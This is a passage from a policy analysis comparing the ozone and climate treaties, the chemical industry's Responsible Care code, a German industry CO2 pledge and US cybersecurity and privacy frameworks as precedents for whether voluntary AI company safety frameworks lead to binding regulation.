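From 1990 they also received money through the Multilateral Fund, which pays to replace equipment, train technicians and control imports. Governments made $965 million available for 2024 to 2026. For the next three years they agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new, although the treaty's technology and economics panel had estimated that $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion was needed. Scientists have also found that the amount of one gas, HFC-23, in the atmosphere does not match the emissions countries report. The ozone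 regime's record of tightening does not guarantee that countries will keep paying for it or report honestly.

### The ozone hole and the chemical companies

Two months after the Vienna conference, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station fell sharply every spring. Researchers had not predicted this "ozone hole", which made an abstract risk easy to picture. But nobody had proved what caused it when governments adopted the protocol in 1987. The 1985 resolution had referred only to a "possibility" that CFCs could significantly deplete ozone. The phrase "scientifically established problem" in the preamble to the amended version of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) was added later.

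Chemical companies had opposed limits for years. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal and plentiful.

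The 1987 protocol created that market, but DuPont did not change its position immediately. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, and Lyon credits that offer with helping to bring about tighter rules.

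This is the clearest example so far of how a weak measure can lead to a stronger one. A 50 percent cut gave companies a reason to invest in replacements. Once they had invested, they could profit from a complete ban. But the new scientific findings came at almost the same time, so it is hard to know how much the protocol contributed to DuPont's change of mind.

Reports that ozone loss was accelerating also helped bring about the faster schedule agreed in the next round, in Copenhagen, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. Industry representatives there argued against stricter limits, and ministers failed to agree on immediate curbs on HCFC production, according to Boyle's *Montreal protocols tightened as ozone hole widens*. Companies that had just started selling HCFCs had an interest in keeping them legal for a while.

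### From the climate convention to Kyoto

In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. They agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Developed countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the wording did not legally bind them. Like the ozone convention, the climate convention provided for regular meetings, national reports and later protocols.

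At first the method worked much as it had for ozone. The parties decided in 1995 that the existing commitments were inadequate, and in December 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol. Developed countries accepted binding targets for 2008 to 2012 that would together reduce their emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels. The move from the convention to binding cuts took five and a half years, compared with two and a half for ozone.

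The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for developing countries, whereas the Montreal Protocol had given them limits that took effect later. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against joining a climate treaty that bound only developed countries, and President Clinton never submitted Kyoto for ratification. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, then the world's largest emitter, and Canada later withdrew.

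In 2012 the remaining parties agreed on a second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020. Japan and Russia did not take part. The new targets were an amendment, so three-quarters of the parties had to ratify them. The targets took legal effect on December 31, 2020, the last day of the period they covered, though some countries applied theirs voluntarily before then. Under the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, equivalent cuts would have become binding within about six months.

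### The Paris cycle of pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with targets that each country chooses for itself. Every five years, each country must submit a "nationally determined contribution", a plan that includes its emissions target, and each plan should go further than the last. The parties also assess their collective progress every five years, starting in 2023, and countries are supposed to take the result into account in their next plans.

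The Paris Agreement legally requires countries to submit a plan but not to meet the target in it. Other countries cannot vote to tighten a country's target without its consent, and the agreement contains no penalties or trade limits for countries that miss their targets or leave. It gave up the binding targets of the Kyoto Protocol in exchange for commitments from many more countries.

The third round of plans, covering the period to 2035, shows that the cycle can get most governments to take part, though many are late. By the end of September 2025, only 60 parties, fewer than a third, had submitted a plan, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025). Ten members of the G20 group of large economies had submitted or announced new targets for 2035, but none had strengthened its target for 2030, Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025)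 reported. By August 2026, 154 parties had a new plan.

The UN Environment Programme estimates each year how much the world would warm if countries carried out their plans. In 2025 it projected 2.3 to 2.5°C by 2100, down from 2.6 to 2.8°C the year before. Changes in method accounted for about 0.1°C of that improvement, and the American withdrawal from the agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. In 2026 the projection rose to 2.6°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the 2026 report, attributed the worse outlook to the withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions.

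The table gives the 2026 estimates from Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), with changes measured from 2025 emissions. The required cuts are for a path where warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then declines.

| Year | Cut if countries fully carry out their pledges | Cut required |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 to 8 percent | 18 percent |
| 2035 | 11 to 15 percent | 45 percent |

The pledges for 2035 would therefore deliver between a quarter and a third of the required cut. The UN's climate secretariat made a more pessimistic estimate in October 2026. It calculated that the new plans would reduce emissions to 6 percent below 2019 levels by 2035, or 9 percent if countries also met their conditional targets, such as those that depend on receiving aid. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of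 what’s needed* (2026). The two UN bodies use different starting years and somewhat different target paths for emissions, but both find that the pledges fall far short.

Existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming, so many countries are not yet on course to keep even these promises. The gap between pledges and policies appeared to shrink in 2026 mostly because the UN stopped counting the American pledge, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

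Projected warming has fallen since 2015, when it stood at 3 to 3.5°C. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since. It is unclear how much of this the Paris Agreement caused. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected when countries adopted the agreement, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). Pledges may have encouraged that growth, but people would have bought cheap solar panels anyway.

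The Paris Agreement has led governments to keep submitting new plans, as its supporters hoped, but regular review has so far tightened the pledges only slightly. The next stocktake is due in 2028.

### Why the two regimes diverged

Both regimes started with a weak convention, so that weakness can't explain the difference between them. Three other explanations are common: scientific certainty, the cost of cutting emissions and the number of producers, and the design of the treaties.

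Scientific certainty alone explains little of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties. Governments agreed to halve CFCs before anyone had proved that these chemicals caused the ozone hole. The evidence that people are warming the planet has become overwhelming since 1992, yet countries have not tightened their pledges to match. New findings did affect the timing of the ozone cuts, and a sudden hole over Antarctica may be more alarming than a gradual rise in temperature. But alarm is different from certainty, and two cases are too few to measure the effect of alarm.

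The difference in phase-out costs fits the history better. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest could sell the replacements to the same customers. Coal and oil companies have no comparable way to profit from a phase-out of their products, which nearly every part of the economy uses. The protocol's terms reflected the concentration of the CFC market. The treaty could take effect with as few as eleven ratifications if those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

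The ozone treaty also provides a test of this explanation, because the same governments, using the same procedures, set weaker limits on chemicals that users could not easily replace. In Copenhagen they agreed to end CFCs within about three years, but they gave HCFCs, the main replacement then available, until 2030. For methyl bromide, a pesticide that many farmers depended on, they agreed only to a freeze.

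HFCs allow a test of treaty design because both the climate and ozone treaties have covered them. Kyoto covered them, among other gases, from 1997, but their use kept growing rapidly for almost two decades. After governments brought them under the Montreal Protocol, world production peaked within seven years. The chemicals and many of their manufacturers were the same, so the change of treaty may well have mattered. The Ozone Secretariat argues that limits on production and consumption suited HFCs better than the climate regime's controls on total emissions, because substitutes existed for many uses.

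That test is imperfect too. Better substitutes were available in 2016 than in 1997, and the European Union had already passed its own limits. In developing countries, HFC production and consumption peaked in 2022, before the amendment required them to limit either. The treaty's secretariat calls this a significant achievement, though it has an interest in crediting the treaty. Most of these countries' limits also depend partly on how much they consumed in 2020 to 2022, which gave them a reason to consume more in those years and less afterwards.

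Even if the Montreal Protocol's design reduced HFCs, it might not work for fossil fuels. Governments probably accepted binding cuts, trade limits and adjustments that didn't need ratification partly because they expected substitutes to be affordable. If so, low expected costs helped produce the strong design, which then helped lower costs further by creating a market for substitutes. Comparing the ozone and climate treaties can't separate these two influences. It also can't separate the effect of low costs from the effect of having few producers, because CFCs had both advantages and fossil fuels have neither.

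## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

AI safety frameworks come from companies, unlike the ozone and climate treaties, which bound governments. One of the best-studied parallels is Responsible Care, a safety code that chemical companies wrote for themselves in the 1980s. Critics of the industry wanted laws that would make companies disclose their chemicals, prevent accidents and stop using the most dangerous substances. There is much better evidence on whether the code made plants safer than on whether it delayed those laws, because researchers could compare members with non-members but can't observe what American chemical law would have been without the code.

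### From Bhopal to an industry code

In December 1984 methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people, most of whom lived nearby. According to the National Academies, the company closed its methyl isocyanate unit at Institute, West Virginia, for several months and installed $5 million worth of safety equipment. On August 11, 1985, other toxic chemicals leaked from the Institute site, and 136 people went to hospital.

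American law did little to prevent such accidents. Montgomery (1986), in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*, found that no federal agency had the authority to make a chemical plant change its processes to prevent a sudden release. Only New Jersey required companies that handled extremely hazardous substances to have a prevention plan.

*Industry's voluntary program* records that the industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started a voluntary programme on local emergency planning in March 1985. Its broader code came from Canada, where chemical producers had written a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. According to *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), several companies hesitated to sign even that, because their lawyers feared a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster,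 the Canadian association made the commitment a condition of membership. The American association adopted its own version in October 1989.

Companies wanted a joint code because the public judged them as a group. Dow Canada found in the early 1980s that people within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow in particular. Further away, people judged Dow by the reputation of the whole industry, so a careful company could suffer for a rival's accident.

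The American code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. Members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but the code didn't specify how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out that a company could meet that requirement by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the code, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

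### Pollution and accidents

King and Lenox followed 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more for their size and sector. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies or plants. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts that it would probably have made anyway.

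Non-members cut pollution faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggested, as one interpretation, that the code directed public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the code may have reduced pollution mainly among firms that never joined.

Comparing members with non-members raises the selection problem again. If companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, members would look worse than non-members even if the code helped. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Their earlier working paper gives Dow as an example. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana, which faced no such pressure.

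Their published study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of the average decline. King and Lenox had suggested that a common code could have this effect by making companies look alike, which makes it harder for campaigners to single out the worst. A company under less pressure may then put less effort into cleaning up.

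The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though even that reduction would save $180 million a year.

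The code therefore seems to have helped with the problem that prompted it but failed on routine pollution. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from everyday emissions. If AI companies behave similarly, their voluntary frameworks should work better against theft of their models than against harms that fall mainly on others.

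### Adding outside checks

By 2002 the association was replacing its codes with a new management system and had added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required every member to get third-party certification. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme. That research relied on emissions reports required by a 1986 law. The law therefore helped to strengthen a voluntary code, whereas supporters of AI pledges usually predict that voluntary commitments will help to strengthen the law.

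Critics had asked for third-party certification, but it produced no measurable improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after certification was introduced, using data from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit.

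The original code covered how companies should manage pollution but didn't limit how much they could emit. A company can pass an audit of this kind by having a plan, a training course and a person in charge, even if its emissions stay the same. Campos made a similar complaint about AI companies' frameworks, which set no limit on acceptable risk. Outside audits may change little until the frameworks include a limit that a company could fail to meet.

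The American nuclear power industry also regulates itself, apparently with more success. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who credited the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute has twice given the federal regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Chemical companies faced no comparable threat for breaking their code.

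### What the industry hoped to achieve

Critics have long argued that the code was meant to forestall regulation. According to the working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, Michael Givel, whose 2007 study drew on confidential industry documents, called it a publicity effort for that purpose.

One such document is the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Expanded Public Outreach Program on Responsible Care* (1990), which the association's board approved on November 5 that year. It lists "a slowing in public desire for regulation" among the results that would show the campaign was succeeding. The board had reason to worry because the share of Americans who thought the industry was under-regulated had risen from 57 percent in 1980 to 74 percent in October 1990. The industry was also spending more to fight ballot measures, from $5 million against one in California in 1986 to nearly $15 million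 against another in 1990.

The board committed about $10 million a year to the campaign. The Environmental Working Group (2001), a campaign group that published many of the industry's internal papers, says that $8.5 million of this was for advertising. By comparison, the Chemical Manufacturers Association planned in 1993 to spend $1.2 million on the department that ran Responsible Care, although members spent far more at their own plants. The association's planning papers from that year, *Advocacy and Responsible Care*, also record that the programme's public advisory panel had found some of the industry's lobbying inconsistent with the code. The association concluded that most such concerns were misunderstandings.

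These papers show what the industry wanted, but they are weaker evidence of what it got. Moffet and colleagues come closer to showing an effect in Canada, where companies had openly hoped to avoid American-style regulation. The industry association said that Canadian officials became more willing to accept voluntary commitments instead of rules on some subjects, such as benzene emissions. The association also used Responsible Care to argue against regulating its members, and lobbied against some of the stronger powers that the government wanted under its main environmental law. Yet it also said that voluntary programmes "need to be backed up by a government willing to actually regulate". The industry struggled to win over the public, who in a 1999 survey still rated it no better than fair at limiting risks to health and the environment.

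A code can also weaken the enforcement of existing laws. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018), Li and Khanna found that American members received fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Their overall chance of an inspection was no lower, because accidents and complaints also trigger visits. Regulators can relax enforcement in this way without new legislation, so a count of new laws would not show it.

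### The laws that passed

The first major law after Bhopal was the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. It passed three years before the American association adopted Responsible Care, so the code can't have delayed it. The industry had an emergency planning programme in 1985, but Congress still passed the law. About 23 states already had community right-to-know laws. Companies had argued that the identities of their chemicals were trade secrets, and the federal Act let them withhold some identities from the public, though not from emergency officials or after an accident.

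The 1986 law also built on a voluntary measure. In June 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced a programme to help towns prepare for a chemical leak, and that November it published guidance with a list of acutely hazardous chemicals (403 by Montgomery's count). Montgomery thought the scheme would achieve little unless planning became compulsory. Congress then used the list to decide which communities had to have an emergency plan. Supporters of AI pledges hope for this kind of codification, although the voluntary scheme came from a government agency and lasted only about a year.

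The companies later used the disclosures they had to make for publicity. In its *Responsible Care Communication* (1995), the Chemical Manufacturers Association urged members to publicise their emissions figures and, if possible, to mention Responsible Care.

The next law is a fairer test of whether Responsible Care forestalled regulation, because the code was already in place. On November 15, 1990, ten days after the association's board approved its publicity campaign, President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that gave the EPA power over accident prevention. The resulting rule, issued in 1996, required plants to report past accidents, analyse worst-case accidents and submit an emergency plan, according to Coming Clean's *Our History*. Responsible Care already asked members to assess their accident risks and write emergency plans, according to Coglianese and Nash's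 *Management-Based Strategies* (2006). The rule therefore extended similar practices to companies that had never joined. It took effect more than a decade after Bhopal, but much of that delay came before the code existed.

Plant security provides the best American evidence that voluntary commitments can forestall regulation. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, officials feared that terrorists could release toxic gas from a chemical plant. The trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, wrote a security code for its members in 2002. It also opposed a bill by Senator Jon Corzine that would have pushed plants towards safer chemicals and processes. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously that July, but the full Senate never voted on it. Four years later, *Chemical Plants Remain Vulnerable to Terrorists* reported a survey of local union leaders about the mainly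 voluntary steps taken since 2001. It concluded that progress had fallen well short of the danger, based on the leaders' impressions rather than plant inspections.

Congress finally authorised federal security standards for high-risk plants in October 2006. The council had come to support federal rules, which would also bind the many companies outside its membership. The law let the government accept security programmes written by industry and barred it from rejecting a plan for lacking any particular measure, so the government could not insist on the safer chemicals Corzine had wanted. Companies' lobbying clearly contributed to the delay and to the weaker terms. It is harder to say how much the code added, since the industry would have opposed Corzine's bill even without the code. Congress let the federal programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, even though the council wanted it renewed.

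Toxic-substances law took much longer to reform. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the EPA to restrict dangerous chemicals, but Montgomery noted in 1986 that the agency had rarely used its main power to do so. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, and Congress did not repair the law until 2016. The American Chemistry Council had called for reform since 2009 and supported the final bill. By then states were passing their own chemical laws, and companies preferred a single national system. The 2016 law required the EPA to evaluate chemicals already on the market and preempted some state restrictions.

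The long wait fits the claim that Responsible Care reduced the pressure for reform. But the weak statute was 13 years older than the American code and probably delayed reform more than the code did. Congress could point to a law already on the books, and the EPA's power under that law looked substantial until the agency tried to use it. People who fear that AI pledges will delay good legislation should worry at least as much about a weak AI statute.

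### An open bargain in Germany

Nobody in the American government promised to hold back a law in return for Responsible Care. German industry got something close to that in March 1995, when its main associations declared that they would try to cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20 percent from 1987 levels by 2005. In return, the government gave voluntary action priority over regulation, suspending a planned ordinance on the use of waste heat and shelving an energy tax on industry.

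"Specific" emissions are emissions per unit of output. If a factory cut these by 20 percent while its output grew by 25 percent, its total emissions would not fall. After criticism, the associations strengthened the declaration in 1996 by dropping the words "up to", moving the starting year to 1990 and accepting monitoring by an independent economic research institute. But starting from 1990 meant counting the fall in emissions when much of East Germany's inefficient industry closed soon afterwards, which took no effort by the companies that had signed.

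In Germany the exchange was explicit, so the motives are clearer than in the American case. It ended in April 1999, four years after the declaration, when a new coalition government introduced an energy tax, though manufacturers paid only a fifth of the standard increase on most of their energy. From 2005 the European Union's emissions trading system put a binding cap on emissions from many of the same plants.

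## Voluntary US frameworks for cybersecurity and consumer privacy

The US government wrote a voluntary cybersecurity standard after a bill failed, whereas the German government shelved a law in return for an industry pledge. The US standard later became compulsory for federal agencies, but a voluntary code on consumer privacy from the same years never became law. Mingyan Liu compared the two US cases for the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026 and concluded that the cybersecurity standard did better because the government could enforce it through its own budgets and contracts.

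Whether it did better depends on the larger goal in each field. In cybersecurity, senators wanted the private companies that run power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure to meet security standards. In privacy, President Obama wanted a law giving consumers enforceable rights over their data.

### A bill that failed twice

Private companies own more than 80 percent of American critical infrastructure. In 2012 Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins sponsored a bill that would have required these companies to protect it against cyberattacks. The US Chamber of Commerce objected, so the sponsors made the scheme voluntary, though they thought this was a mistake. The revised bill offered liability protection and technical help to companies that joined, and let industry groups help develop the standards. The Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, complained in the Congressional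 Record (2012) that even the voluntary version did not satisfy the Chamber.

The Chamber opposed the bill because it expected the voluntary scheme to lead to a compulsory one. *US Senate fails to approve cybersecurity measure* (Lardner, 2012) reports that the Chamber called the scheme a "springboard" to federal regulation and said the administration had the intent and the leverage to take the next step. Supporters of AI pledges make the same prediction, but the Chamber saw it as a reason to kill the bill. Republicans also argued that the bill would raise companies' costs without reducing their risks by much. On August 2 the bill won 52 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed to advance. The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time* reports that a second attempt also failed.

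President Obama then issued an executive order in February 2013, which the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) describes as an effort to address cybersecurity in the absence of legislation. The voluntary framework therefore can't have caused the bill's defeat. It resembles the climate programmes that Lyon described, which American governments offered after losing a fight for something stronger.

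### A standard that Congress kept voluntary

The White House's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to publish a framework for reducing cyber risks. It also took steps that could lead to stronger measures. Regulators had to report whether they had clear authority to base requirements on the framework, and officials had 120 days to advise on adding security standards to government purchasing. But the order gave no agency new power to regulate.

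On February 12, 2014, NIST met the deadline by publishing a framework based on existing industry standards. It sorts security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A hospital might list its computers and patient records, restrict access to them, watch for intruders, plan its response to an attack and practise restoring the records. Like the chemical industry's code, the framework organises the work without setting a required minimum level of security.

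That December, both chambers of Congress passed the *Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014* on the same day. The act gave NIST a lasting role in developing such standards, which had to be "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led". It gave no regulatory authority to any federal, state or local agency.

The act also barred agencies from regulating companies based on information the companies gave NIST for this work, though existing reporting duties still applied. This matters for AI because METR and other supporters of company frameworks expect regulators to learn from the voluntary stage. A clause like this may make companies more candid, but it also blocks one way a voluntary scheme could help regulators write binding rules.

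### How the framework became compulsory for agencies

Federal law already required each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to evaluate its computer security every year. In 2016 officials reorganised the evaluation questions around NIST's five functions, largely by consolidating and reformatting the previous year's questions, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *FY 2016 Inspector General Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* (2016). Auditors scored each function on a five-level scale, and an agency's programme had to reach level four to count as effective. An audit of the Securities and Exchange Commission found that it had reached level two on three functions and level three on the other two.

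Agencies therefore had to answer for their performance under the framework about a year before anyone ordered them to use it. President Trump did so in May 2017 through the White House's *Executive Order 13800* (2017), under which each agency head "shall use" the framework, effective immediately. Each also had to submit a report on the agency's risks within 90 days.

Agencies had to write a plan for adopting the framework by July 14. They also had to submit risk reports, but OMB, the budget office, kept the extra work small by accepting security figures that agencies already had to submit. This reuse supports Liu's observation that the change went smoothly because the officials, audits and reporting systems were already in place.

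The evidence for budget pressure is weaker. Liu writes that agencies with poor results risked having OMB flag or cut their requests for technology spending. OMB had matched its budget guidance to the framework, so agencies had to use the framework's categories when they requested money. But neither the 2017 order nor the main text of OMB's memo contains such a threat. The order requires a plan to meet "unmet budgetary needs", which suggests that some agencies might get more money. Under the order, the president will hold agency heads accountable, but OMB's *Federal Cybersecurity Risk Determination Report and Action Plan*, published under the order, still listed "Lack of Accountability for Managing Risks" among its four findings.

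### Little information about private companies

The framework remains voluntary for most private companies. The 2017 order offered infrastructure operators support and did not require them to adopt anything.

The government doesn't know how many organizations use the framework. Congress had asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check on progress every two years. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of 16 infrastructure sectors. They had taken initial steps to do so in four more and none in the remaining nine. In 11 sectors, the responsible agencies could not identify any improvements from the framework. Officials named its voluntary nature as one of the obstacles. Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022) explains that the agencies had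 no power to demand the information and had to rely on surveys and industry groups.

GAO did report that use of the recommended safeguards rose by about 32 percent among 146 water utilities that the Environmental Protection Agency had assessed. But those utilities had asked for the assessments, so they were probably more interested in security than most. Liu argues that private companies gradually adopted the framework as their default because government contracts and audits relied on it. That may be true, but the government has too little data to confirm it.

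### A defence in court

State legislatures gave companies a different reason to use the framework. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) traces Ohio's law to a 2012 breach at the insurer Nationwide that exposed millions of records. Investigations and settlement talks lasted five years. Companies were legally required to maintain "reasonable security", but nobody in the talks could define it. Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, asked a group of outside experts which practices companies should follow and how to get them to do so. The group thought frightening companies had failed and recommended rewarding them instead.

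Under the resulting 2018 law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence, called a safe harbour, if it maintained a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Eleven standards qualify, including NIST's framework and the federal rules for health records. The law does not require any company to adopt one, and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce praised it as "truly voluntary" in *Ohio Chamber Supports Business Cybersecurity Safe Harbor*.

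Other states followed with weaker or broader protection. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026).

| State | In force from | What a company must do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2018 | Follow a recognised framework | A defence to negligence and similar claims over a breach |
| Utah | 2021 | Follow a recognised framework | A defence that can also cover a poor response or failure to notify people |
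| Connecticut | 2021 | Follow a recognised framework | No punitive damages, barring gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Iowa | 2023 | Follow a recognised framework | A defence much like Ohio's |
| Tennessee | 2024 | Avoid gross negligence and wilful misconduct | No liability in class actions |
| Texas | 2025 | Follow a recognised framework and have fewer than 250 employees | No exemplary damages |
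| Nebraska | 2025 | Avoid gross negligence and wilful misconduct | No liability in class actions |

Liu counts Connecticut among the states that give companies a full defence, but Connecticut's law only protects them from punitive damages. Tennessee and Nebraska protect companies even if they follow no framework, so these states limit the public's power to sue without requiring better security in return. Once legislators accept that companies deserve protection from lawsuits over breaches, they may stop making that protection conditional on following a framework.

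Ohio's version can become stricter without a vote in the legislature. When the publisher of a framework revises it, companies that rely on it have a year to conform to the new version, according to the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. If NIST raises its standard, companies must meet the higher standard to keep using the defence. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure similarly let governments tighten limits without ratifying a new treaty.

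NIST's influence on these laws is hard to determine. Nevada began protecting businesses that followed the payment card industry's security standard in 2010, before NIST's framework existed. In 2016 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, recommended another recognised set of security controls as the test of reasonable security. Without NIST's framework, Ohio could still have passed a safe harbour based on the other ten standards.

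Safe harbours also depend on the threat of legal action, because a defence is little use to a company that nobody can sue. Rutan & Tucker noted that when Ohio acted, nearly two dozen states already had data security laws that exposed careless companies to fines, lawsuits or enforcement.

### The privacy law that never came

The Obama administration published its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012. According to Liu, it set out seven rights over personal data, which companies could adopt through voluntary codes of conduct. Obama also promised to "work with Congress to put them into law".

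In 2015 the administration released a draft bill that would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the principles. Industry said the bill would hold back innovation. Privacy and consumer groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and Consumer Watchdog, said it was full of loopholes and would preempt stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored it, so it was never introduced.

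The privacy groups' objection shows how a voluntary code can fail to become law even when its supporters want legislation. People who already had strong state laws stood to lose from a weaker federal one, as with the AI bill that senators were negotiating in September 2026.

Eleven years after the 2015 draft, Liu still treats the Privacy Bill of Rights as a plan that never became law, and names Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act among the state laws filling gaps in federal policy. States therefore regulated privacy even though the draft failed. Its failure may even have helped them, since the draft would have overridden some of their laws.

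### Did budgets and contracts make the difference?

Liu argues that the executive branch could give orders to its own agencies but had no similar power over Facebook or Google. This explains well why the framework became compulsory for agencies, but it doesn't show that the framework came closer to the 2012 bill's goal of securing private infrastructure. If success means a federal law binding private companies, the cybersecurity framework and the privacy code both failed.

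The president could have ordered agencies to apply the seven privacy rights to their own records. That would have made the privacy code binding inside government too, but it would have done nothing for people whose data private companies held. The cases differ partly because an agency that improves its own security removes some of the danger, whereas most of the practices that worried privacy advocates took place between companies and their customers.

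Liu's account is weaker on contracts. Liu writes that procurement rules required contractors to follow the framework, but the 2013 order only commissioned advice on purchasing standards, and the 2017 order's requirement applied to agency heads. Auditors did check whether agencies' contracts included suitable security requirements, but those checks concerned systems that contractors ran for the government and would not have covered the rest of a contractor's business.

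Partisan conflict partly explains this record. Republicans blocked the 2012 bill, but both parties supported the 2014 act, and President Trump, a Republican, made his Democratic predecessor's framework compulsory for agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the proposals in Trump's order echoed those of the previous administration. The parties could therefore agree on the framework as long as it didn't bind companies. Liu also describes privacy as politically divisive, but both industry and consumer advocates objected to the 2015 draft, so party loyalty can't be the whole reason it failed.

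Cost to industry explains both cases better. Business groups fought the 2012 bill and the 2015 draft, but the Ohio Chamber welcomed a law that gave companies a benefit and imposed no duties. The privacy rights would also have threatened the income of companies that sell advertising based on personal data, whereas better security protects a company's own systems as well as its customers. On this explanation, the framework advanced wherever it cost private companies little, and government budgets mattered mainly because they let officials act without the companies' consent.

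The Chamber's prediction was wrong for most of its members. More than a decade after NIST published the framework, the government has required its own agencies to use it but has not required most businesses to do so. The framework may have made a binding law less urgent, but a compulsory scheme could not pass the Senate even before the framework existed, so there is little sign that the framework displaced one.

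### The government as a customer for AI

Liu thinks AI standards could follow the same route as cybersecurity standards, because the federal government buys a lot of AI and selling to it improves a company's reputation with other buyers. A bipartisan House bill led by Representative Ted Lieu would require agencies to use NIST's guidelines on AI risk, according to Pub K Group's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The bill would resemble the 2017 order, except that a later president could not revoke a statute unilaterally.

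Government purchasing rules can influence companies that want government business. Suppose agencies would buy only models that had passed an outside safety test. A developer might test all its models that way because keeping one set of procedures is cheaper, and the rule would then protect everyone who uses them. Or it could sell the government a separate, tested version and leave its public model unchanged. A developer with enough private customers could ignore the rule altogether.

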